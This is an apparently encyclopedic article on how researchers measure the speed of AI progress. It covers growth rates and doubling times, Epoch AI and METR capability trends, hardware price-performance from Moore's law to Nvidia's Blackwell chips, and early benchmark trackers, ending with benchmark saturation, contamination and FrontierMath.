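# Measuring the speed of AI progress: trackers of hardware, benchmark scores and frontier capability

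## What it means to measure the speed of AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed unit, so researchers who measure its speed pick something they can count, record it at successive dates and work out how quickly it changes. They may count the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys, the computation used to train a model, a model's score on a test, or the length of the jobs it can finish. A tracker is a chart or dataset of such measurements that someone keeps up to date. One of the best known is *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026 from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on models, chips and data centres. Another comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Forecasters extrapolate from the trends, and some AI companies now refer to them in their safety policies.

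### Level, speed and acceleration

"Progress" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse. The level of capability is how much the best models can do on a given date. Speed is how much that level changes in a year, and acceleration is how much the speed changes. A new record raises the level, but models would keep setting records even if progress were slow, so measuring speed also requires knowing the size of each improvement and the time between improvements.

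The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many tests, illustrates the difference between level, speed and acceleration. A model's score is a level, such as the 162.5 points Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The speed is how fast the best scores rise. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best scores among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year, so the move from 6 to 14 is an acceleration. Since September 2024, though, a straight line has fit the scores well, so progress has been faster than before but has not kept accelerating.

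A quantity can also grow by a larger amount each year while its growth rate falls. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose sales start at 1 unit a quarter. They reach 6 units after a year of sixfold growth and 15 units after another year at the lower rate. Sales rose by 5 units in the first year and 9 in the second, so it is correct to say either that they sped up in units or that their growth rate slowed. Researchers normally quote the growth rate for quantities that multiply, so "slower" means a smaller factor per year, even if the gain in units is larger.

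Estimates of speed are less precise than estimates of level, and estimates of acceleration are less precise still, because a speed is calculated from differences between uncertain levels and an acceleration from differences between uncertain speeds. In an analysis with data to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best ECI scores. After the bend, the line rose by 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The slope ratio, the rate of progress after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, was 1.85, but its interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

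### Inputs and outputs

Some trackers follow inputs, which are the chips, money, electricity, data and computation that developers use to make a model. Others follow outputs, meaning what the finished model can do.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second, and price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance depends on which speed and which expenses are counted. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses each chip's theoretical peak speed and purchase price, leaving out electricity and cooling. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released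 in 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) for GPT-4, released in 2023.

The basic tool for measuring output is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. A tracker built on a single benchmark therefore eventually levels off, even if models are still improving. Another output measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

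A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. When METR (2026) switched to a new harness, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. The 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes under the old harness to 6.0 under the new one, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals around these figures are wide, and METR considers the overall effect fairly small, but the drop in scores was statistically significant for GPT-4o and one other model.

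People track inputs because more input has generally produced more output. Inputs and outputs still need to be tracked separately, because a higher score can come from a better method or just from more spending, and a plot of record scores alone doesn't show what each record cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. They therefore held the score fixed and tracked the price of reaching it. They found that this price was falling about 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

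### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic plots

Many of these quantities, the inputs especially, grow by a roughly constant factor each year. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × gᵗ

It has doubled when gᵗ = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, so the doubling time in months is

T = 12 ln 2 / ln g

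and in the other direction g = 2^(12/T). The number 12 ln 2 is about 8.32. For training compute, which Epoch AI's dashboard puts at 5× a year, ln 5 is 1.61 and T is 8.32 / 1.61, or 5.2 months. For a growth factor of 2.5 the logarithm is 0.92 and T about 9 months. For 1.49, a rise of 49% a year, it is 0.40, which gives about 21 months, or 1.7 years. The dashboard also expresses these rates in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

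| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.7 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

Doubling times can mislead when compared by eye, because halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every 10.3 months grows about 2.2× a year, and one that doubles twice as often grows about 5× a year.

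Growth of this kind is hard to draw on an ordinary axis. Epoch AI's trend for training compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. On a chart ten centimetres tall, the 2020 value would sit a hundredth of a millimetre above zero, and everything before the last year or two would look flat. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 takes as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000, and a factor of 10,000 becomes four equal steps. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, uses this scale for a chart of the largest training runs since 2010. The formula shows why it helps. Taking logarithms turns gᵗ into a straight line,

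log Q(t) = log Q₀ + t log g

with a slope of log g. Constant percentage growth is then a straight line, faster growth a steeper one, and an upward bend means that the growth rate has itself gone up.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot already represents exponential growth, so "acceleration" on such a plot means growth faster than exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting any curves, so an exponential curve through those logarithms would mean double-exponential growth in the horizons themselves. Epoch AI plots ECI scores on a linear axis without taking logarithms. The ECI's zero is arbitrary (the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80, and the index has no doubling time.

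### How a frontier trend is fitted

Companies release many models that are not meant to be their best, such as small, cheap versions for everyday use. An average over all releases would depend on how common these small models are as well as how fast the best models improve. To track the best models, researchers fit a frontier trend, which uses only models that set a record when released.

A model counts as record-setting if its score beats that of every model released before it. In Epoch AI's ECI data, OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed within about ten weeks but scored between 139.7 and 141.8, so they don't count. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record, 144.6, in March 2025. The data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 contain 13 record-setting reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to their scores by minimizing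 the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope of that line is the 14 points a year.

To estimate how far the slope might be off, Epoch AI refitted the line on 500 resampled versions of the index and took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes as a 90% interval. It used the same refits, with an allowance for the scatter of models around the line, to calculate a band where the next record model should fall. In June 2026 that band was 8 points wide, more than half a year of progress at the fitted speed, so one impressive or disappointing release is weak evidence that the speed has changed.

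Some records beat the previous one by very little. For example, o3-pro counts as a record because it scored 147.5 where o3 had scored 147.1, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty of either score. A period with more frequent releases also contributes more points to the fit, and can look like faster progress for that reason alone. Epoch AI checked for this in its 2026 report by also fitting daily values interpolated between records, and its main conclusions held.

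### What the start date and the choice of models do to the slope

The choice of start date can affect a measured growth rate more than any choice made in the fitting. For the 50% time horizon, METR reported a doubling time of 196.5 days counting from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024, equivalent to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. A later start date reveals a real change of pace sooner but leaves fewer points to fit, and METR had only 11 record-setting models in total. Hardware figures are just as sensitive. Epoch AI derived the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar from 12 quarters of data, in which performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year afterwards.

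The measured speed also depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower estimates for the earlier models and a higher one for the later model made the trend steeper.

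The measured growth rate also depends on which models are counted. In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1× a year for all notable models since 2010, and 5.3× for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. For notable language models since 2017 it found 9.5×, probably because language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems in the rest of the field. Even two outliers can change the result. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, programs that play the board game Go, used exceptional amounts of computation for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the measured growth among the ten largest models after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, because they raise the early part of the trend line.

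The published intervals do not account for choices of this sort. The 90% interval was 3.7× to 4.6× for all notable models and 7.4× to 12.2× for language models. The two do not overlap because each reflects only the scatter among the models selected and treats the selection as fixed.

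## Hardware performance: from Moore's law to AI chips

Computing hardware has the longest record of any input to AI, because engineers plotted its progress decades before anyone plotted the progress of AI models. The best-known trend comes from Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) examined the cost of integrated circuits, pieces of silicon that each hold many transistors and other components. Adding components spreads a circuit's cost over more of them but also produces more faulty circuits, so at any given time the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had doubled roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for this rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

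The projection held. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had added newer data with a larger share of microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. The measured rate therefore depended on which products he included.

### Dating machine intelligence from hardware prices

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but people who wanted to forecast AI needed to know how much computation a dollar buys. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the robotics researcher Moravec (1998) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 had bought since 1900, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). It grew about a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years, and Moravec estimated that by the late 1990s it was doubling every 12 months.

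To predict a date for AI from this curve, Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to do the work of a brain. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its chess hardware at 3 million MIPS, 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. The check is weak because he had no separate evidence for that efficiency.

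The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the estimated computing power of the human brain. Moravec thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do, so he set his threshold at brain-level computing power for about $1,000, which he expected computers to reach in the 2020s. He thought machines might take about half a century to match people at the hardest skills.

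Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used the same method on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so his curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic plot. He estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure, but because growth was speeding up, he still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he halved the brain estimate but kept the date.

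Kurzweil also based his best-known date, 2045 for the "singularity" (a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow), on hardware trends. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructed his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for all living human brains combined.

Moravec and Kurzweil both assumed that software would keep up with hardware. Moravec wrote that AI machines tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware. Kurzweil called brain-level hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected researchers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design.

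Epoch AI's price data for AI chips allow a rough test of the hardware half of these forecasts. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on such chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This figure excludes the cost of the rest of the computer, and the comparison counts each operation as one of Moravec's instructions. On those terms, hardware had almost reached Moravec's threshold in the middle of the decade he named. Kurzweil's threshold was more than 200 times the 2025 figure, and hardware would reach it around 2039 at growth of 49% a year.

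The $1,000 threshold looks worse. AI Impacts noted in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, so employers would pay for a far more expensive one. Grace (2015) calculated that, if Moravec was right about the brain, suitable hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker by about 2009. No computer was doing such a worker's job in 2009, so either the brain needs more computation than Moravec thought or hardware wasn't the main thing missing.

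Companies have since used their most expensive computers for AI, which Moravec thought unlikely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that the hardware of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion. Moravec did expect developers to train AI on central computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machine inside a robot, but Colossus is about two million times as powerful as the machine he considered equivalent to a human brain. His assumption that AI follows hardware has held up reasonably well, but much of the hardware came from bigger budgets, which his curve of computation per dollar could not have predicted.

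### What a chip's headline speed means

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A chip's advertised speed is its peak speed, the number of operations it would perform per second if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AI training typically reaches only 20% to 70% of this peak, and common supercomputing tasks only 5% to 20%.

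The peak also depends on precision, the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses to store each number. A 32-bit number can take about 4 billion values, a 16-bit number 65,536, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them each second. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding fairly well, although developers often keep higher precision for training to protect accuracy.

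Another large gain comes from matrix-multiplication units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and these units multiply a whole block at once instead of one pair of numbers at a time. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, they are on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

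Chip makers can therefore quote very different speed-ups for the same pair of chips, such as Nvidia's V100, from 2017, and its H100, from 2022. Colossus has 200,000 chips of the H100 generation and performs 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 16 bits, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. It is a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, an older American supercomputer with 27,648 V100s, which puts each V100 at roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴. At equal precision, then, the H100 is seven to eight times as fast. With 8-bit numbers its peak doubles to about 2 × 10¹⁵, and an advertiser who compares this with the V100's 16-bit speed can claim a factor of 15. The shorter numbers account for a doubling and the better chip for the rest. Over five years, the equal-precision gain is 1.5× a year and the advertised gain 1.7×. Comparing different precisions can also make the newer chip look slower, because an H100 doing ordinary 32-bit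 arithmetic performs only about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second, fewer than a V100 at 16 bits.

A chip's speed also depends on how quickly it can get data from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory each second, about 3.3 trillion bytes for the H100. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the chip must perform about 600 operations on each number it fetches to reach its 16-bit peak. It can come close to that peak in training because it processes many examples together and reuses each number. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each new piece of text, so it spends much of its time waiting for data unless it serves many users at once.

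Large models don't fit on one chip, so the rate at which chips exchange data, called interconnect bandwidth, also matters. Nvidia's own links give the H100 about 900 billion bytes a second. That is seven times what the standard connection inside a computer provides, but only about a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth.

### Epoch AI's hardware studies of 2022 and 2023

Epoch AI's first study of these trends, in 2022, covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. For the 2023 study, Epoch AI used 1,948 GPUs of all kinds and a separate set of 47 chips that researchers had used in notable AI experiments since 2010. Its price for each chip was the release price, adjusted for inflation and spread over two years of use. For chips that companies only rent out, it took Google's cloud price and removed an assumed profit margin of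 40%. These were the results for the 47 AI chips:

| Quantity | Doubling time in years (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at 32 bits | 2.3 (2.1 to 2.6) |
| Speed per dollar at 32 bits | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Speed per watt at 32 bits | 3.0 (2.7 to 3.3) |
| Memory capacity | 4 (3 to 6) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 (3 to 5) |

Memory improved at little more than half the pace of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are harder to keep busy in each new generation of chips. Engineers call this problem the memory wall.

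The speed trends cover 32-bit arithmetic, for which the most data existed, and leave out the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI estimated that those gains added the equivalent of three to nine years of ordinary progress. They come in jumps, when developers change format. The pace within each format is much the same. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed rose by 36% a year. Chip designers can shorten the formats only a limited number of times, since going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible after that.

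### Price-performance since 2023

The 2023 study gave every chip model equal weight, whether it sold in thousands or in millions. For its current series, Epoch AI weights chips by sales. It adds up the performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits used to represent each number. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its score is the same in both formats, and switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as progress.

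The series begins at 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 and ends at 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate of 49% a year has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The flat stretch to mid-2024 and the rapid rise afterwards reflect the timing of Nvidia's product generations. In 2023 and early 2024, buyers spent mostly on the H100 and its close relative, the H200. Nvidia then released its Blackwell generation. Blackwell's GB200 delivers about 1.75 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 about 2.3 times. Blackwell chips took 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Epoch AI holds the price of most chips constant after launch, so nearly all the measured gain comes from buyers moving to newer models, and the series will probably flatten again between generations.

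Growth of 49% a year may not be faster than before. The 2023 study's doubling time of 2.1 years corresponds to 39% a year, with an interval of about 27% to 54%, so the two estimates overlap, and they count performance differently. Comparing individual chips also suggests a steady pace. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, a 37-fold improvement per dollar over nine years, or 49% a year.

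The average hides large differences between sellers. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its considerable profit. If Google's share of the market grew, measured price-performance would rise even if no chip improved.

### Chip sales, supercomputers and data centres

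The computing power sold each quarter depends on both how much buyers spend and how much performance each dollar buys. It grew about sixfold during 2023, although performance per dollar did not rise. The growth came from spending, which rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $15.5 billion in the last, according to Epoch AI. By contrast, between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending grew 1.6-fold and performance per dollar grew 1.8-fold.

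Epoch AI sees some signs that the 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024 is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its next chips, called Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other suppliers are expanding quickly. *AI chips*, a list of Epoch AI's recent findings, reports that the total computing power of Google's TPUs shipped through the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

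Individual AI supercomputers have grown at a similar rate. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their speed at 16 bits grew 2.5× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, which together account for the increase. Power demand rose 2× a year and hardware cost 1.9×, so speed per dollar improved by about 32% a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), a little below the estimates for chips alone. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity because companies report their systems unevenly, but the fit depends mainly on the largest systems, which are the hardest to hide.

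Pilz and colleagues also extrapolated their trends to June 2030. If those trends continued, the leading system would then have two million chips, contain hardware worth $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to be the main constraint.

So far the largest sites have grown faster than that trend. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Colossus had about 100,000 in September 2024, and in June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since then, or grown 3.3× a year. By November 2026 the record was about 1.5 million, held by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). If the record had grown 2.5× a year from Colossus's size in March 2025, it would have been only about 900,000.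 The largest site for which Epoch AI gives a date, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth would then slow to a doubling in about 11 months, although companies may have unannounced plans.

### MLPerf: timing a whole system

Peak speeds come from specification sheets, while MLPerf measures how complete systems perform. This set of tests began in 2018, and the industry consortium MLCommons took it over in 2020. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a prescribed model on a prescribed dataset to a fixed quality. Chip designers, server makers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google, Intel and Dell, submit results.

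Training times have fallen much faster than chips have improved. One test runs a small part of the training of a model the size of GPT-3. In June 2023 Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave finished it in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s. That November Nvidia finished it in 3.9 minutes, 2.8 times as fast, using three times as many H100s (10,752). By June 2024 the time was down to 3.4 minutes on 11,616 H100s. That is a slightly larger improvement than the extra chips account for, and better software probably explains the rest. Over longer periods new chips, lower precision and faster networks also contribute.

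An MLPerf record therefore measures both how good the chips are and how well a company can make many of them work together. Tracking the chips alone requires comparing entries that use the same number of chips, and there may be few such entries. Companies also choose whether to take part and which systems to enter. Pilz and colleagues judged that such voluntary submissions provide too little data for reliable trends.

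### The case for tracking by chip architecture

A single growth rate for "AI chips" mixes several changes, including changes in what counts as one chip. A Blackwell GPU, for instance, combines two large pieces of silicon in one package where the H100 has one, so part of its gain in speed per chip comes from the added silicon. Differences in number format and memory also complicate the comparison. Analysts could separate these changes by tracking each architecture (a family of chips with a common design) on its own. They could record each family's speed in every format, along with its memory, interconnect and price, and then follow how buyers move from one family to the next.

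The strongest evidence for tracking more than operations per second comes from running finished models. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for this task and accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Tracking only operations per second would have underestimated the growth in that capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

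The drawback is a shortage of data. In 2023 Epoch AI had data on only eight chips with tensor cores for 16-bit numbers and did not estimate a trend for them. Its database now covers more than 180 AI chips, but a single family still contains only a handful, and a chip's speed barely changes after launch. The result would be a series of jumps in speed, each with a price. Estimating a growth rate still requires averaging across families, as Epoch AI's sales-weighted series does.

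### From hardware speed to capability

Hardware figures are most useful for estimating what a developer could do. At full speed, Colossus 2 would perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 20% to 70% of that speed, it could perform the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in 5 to 19 hours. This calculation does not predict how good a model SpaceXAI will train there, because that also depends on the data, the training methods and how the company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

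Sales figures are an even less direct measure of the computing power behind the best models. Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the computing power available to frontier developers can grow faster than the total if they take a larger share, or more slowly if other users outbid them.

Moravec described an extreme case of this gap. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers were short of money and moved to ever cheaper machines, so their programs kept running at around 1 MIPS. Someone forecasting AI progress from hardware trends alone would have expected too much during those thirty years. The same method would predict too little today, because the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a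 year.

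## The first trackers of benchmark scores, from 2017

In 2017, two groups set out to collect the AI test scores scattered across thousands of research papers. Tom Simonite's Wired article *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?* described both projects. It opened with Microsoft's claim that its software transcribed phone calls as accurately as people, missing one word in 20. Microsoft had already claimed to match humans the previous October, but researchers at IBM and the data company Appen then showed that people were more accurate than Microsoft had thought. Microsoft had to cut its error rate by another 12% before repeating the claim. Both groups hoped that a record of many such results would help people tell progress from hype.

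### The EFF notebook and the AI Index

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, launched its tracker in June 2017. EFF explained that no single place listed the best results across machine learning, and that it wanted to know which kinds of AI already called for legal, political or safety work.

Eckersley and Nasser's (2017) tracker, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, was a notebook, a web page that combines text, charts and the code that draws them. It had three layers. A problem is a broad ability, such as recognising what a picture shows. A metric is one way of testing that ability, usually with a public dataset, and a measurement is the score a particular program achieved on a particular date. Eckersley and Nasser entered many scores by hand from research papers, used short programs to import others from websites, and drew on eight existing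 collections, including a Swedish association's records of computer chess and Grace's study of progress in algorithms.

The charts covered fields including image and speech recognition, translation, reading comprehension, chess and Atari video games. Ideally, a metric specified the training data as well as the task, because the amount of data could determine whether programs passed. For instance, programs had solved Facebook's bAbI reading test when trained on 10,000 examples of each kind of question, but not with 1,000. The notebook's metric for general ability was whether a single system could solve every other solved problem in the document. Eckersley and Nasser marked it as unsolved. They maintained the project only during 2017.

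A Stanford-led group launched the second project, the AI Index, in November 2017, and it is still running. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), the index was meant to measure AI the way gross domestic product measures the American economy and the S&P 500 measures the American stock market. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, said people discussing AI were in many ways "flying blind".

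*The 2017 AI Index Report*, the first edition of an index now published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), followed at least 18 measures. It divides them into volume of activity ("how much") and technical performance ("how good"). Among the activity measures, the number of active AI startups had risen 14-fold since 2000, and academic publishing on AI had risen ninefold in 20 years. These figures reflect effort, so they are closer to inputs than to measures of capability. For technical performance, the report relied on test results, and EFF was one of its data suppliers.

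Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that such measures would help regulators with matters like privacy. He told Simonite that policymakers needed a high-level grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than "granular measures of progress". Ray Perrault, one of the AI Index's leaders, expected researchers and funding agencies to look for the areas with the most momentum or the greatest need of new ideas, and said that banks and consulting companies had already called. Peter Eckersley of EFF argued that data on how quickly software was learning the core tasks of an occupation could inform policy debates about job losses. He said the scores had already helped convince him that AI safety and security was a relevant and perhaps urgent field of research.

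Calo was right that no score can settle how much privacy people should have. The speed of AI progress matters more for questions of timing, such as how soon a government should prepare for software that can do a certain job. But Eckersley's argument requires tests that resemble the job, and most tests in the notebook covered much narrower skills.

### Why a single benchmark is a poor long-run gauge

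A benchmark score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so even steady progress doesn't produce a steady rise. A common statistical model gives the chance p that a system of ability a will complete a task of difficulty d as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

If all the tasks are equally hard, p is also the expected score on the whole test. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year and the first score is 5%. The scores in the following six years are 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. The gain is about 8 points in the first year, 23 in each of the third and fourth, and 7 in the sixth. The scores plotted over time form an S-shaped curve, which looks like progress speeding up and then slowing down, although ability grew at a constant rate.

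ImageNet, the best-known image recognition contest, followed roughly this path. Programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. According to the contest's published results, the winner's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 16% in 2012, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017. The score rose by about 12 points in the first two years and by little more than one in the last two. Progress had not necessarily slowed that much, because the winners still eliminated over a third of the remaining errors between 2015 and 2017. With so few errors left, that could raise the score only slightly.

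The real ceiling on a benchmark score is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU Math (exam questions) to 42% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the rates for the full benchmarks are probably lower.

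Leaked answers have the opposite effect. Language models learn from huge collections of text, and if these include a test and its answers, a model can score well from memory, which researchers call contamination. In 2025 critics suggested that Meta may have trained its Llama 4 model on test data, which Meta disputed. One way to check for contamination is to rebuild a test with new material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The newer tasks may also be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

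When a test becomes too easy to measure further progress, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, got a harder version in 2024, MMLU-Pro, with ten possible answers per question. Models typically score 16% to 33% lower on it. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo also widened, from 1% on MMLU to 9% on MMLU-Pro. But by early 2026 the 15 best models all scored between 87% and 91.2% on MMLU-Pro, so it was becoming too easy as well.

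Eckersley and Nasser had noticed the problem of changing tests in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that used new questions each year. They suggested also giving each year's questions to the best chatbots from earlier years, which would have made results from different years comparable. Epoch AI's capabilities index later linked many benchmarks through models that had been tested on more than one of them.

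### FrontierMath and SWE-bench: when the test is wrong

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may run Python code while it works and must submit a short program that returns the answer. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 with 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

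Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, or six problems. Over two runs it solved eight different problems in total. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, so a high score from an OpenAI model invites suspicion. But five of the eight were among the 20 problems OpenAI could not see, so this small sample shows no sign that access to the answers helped.

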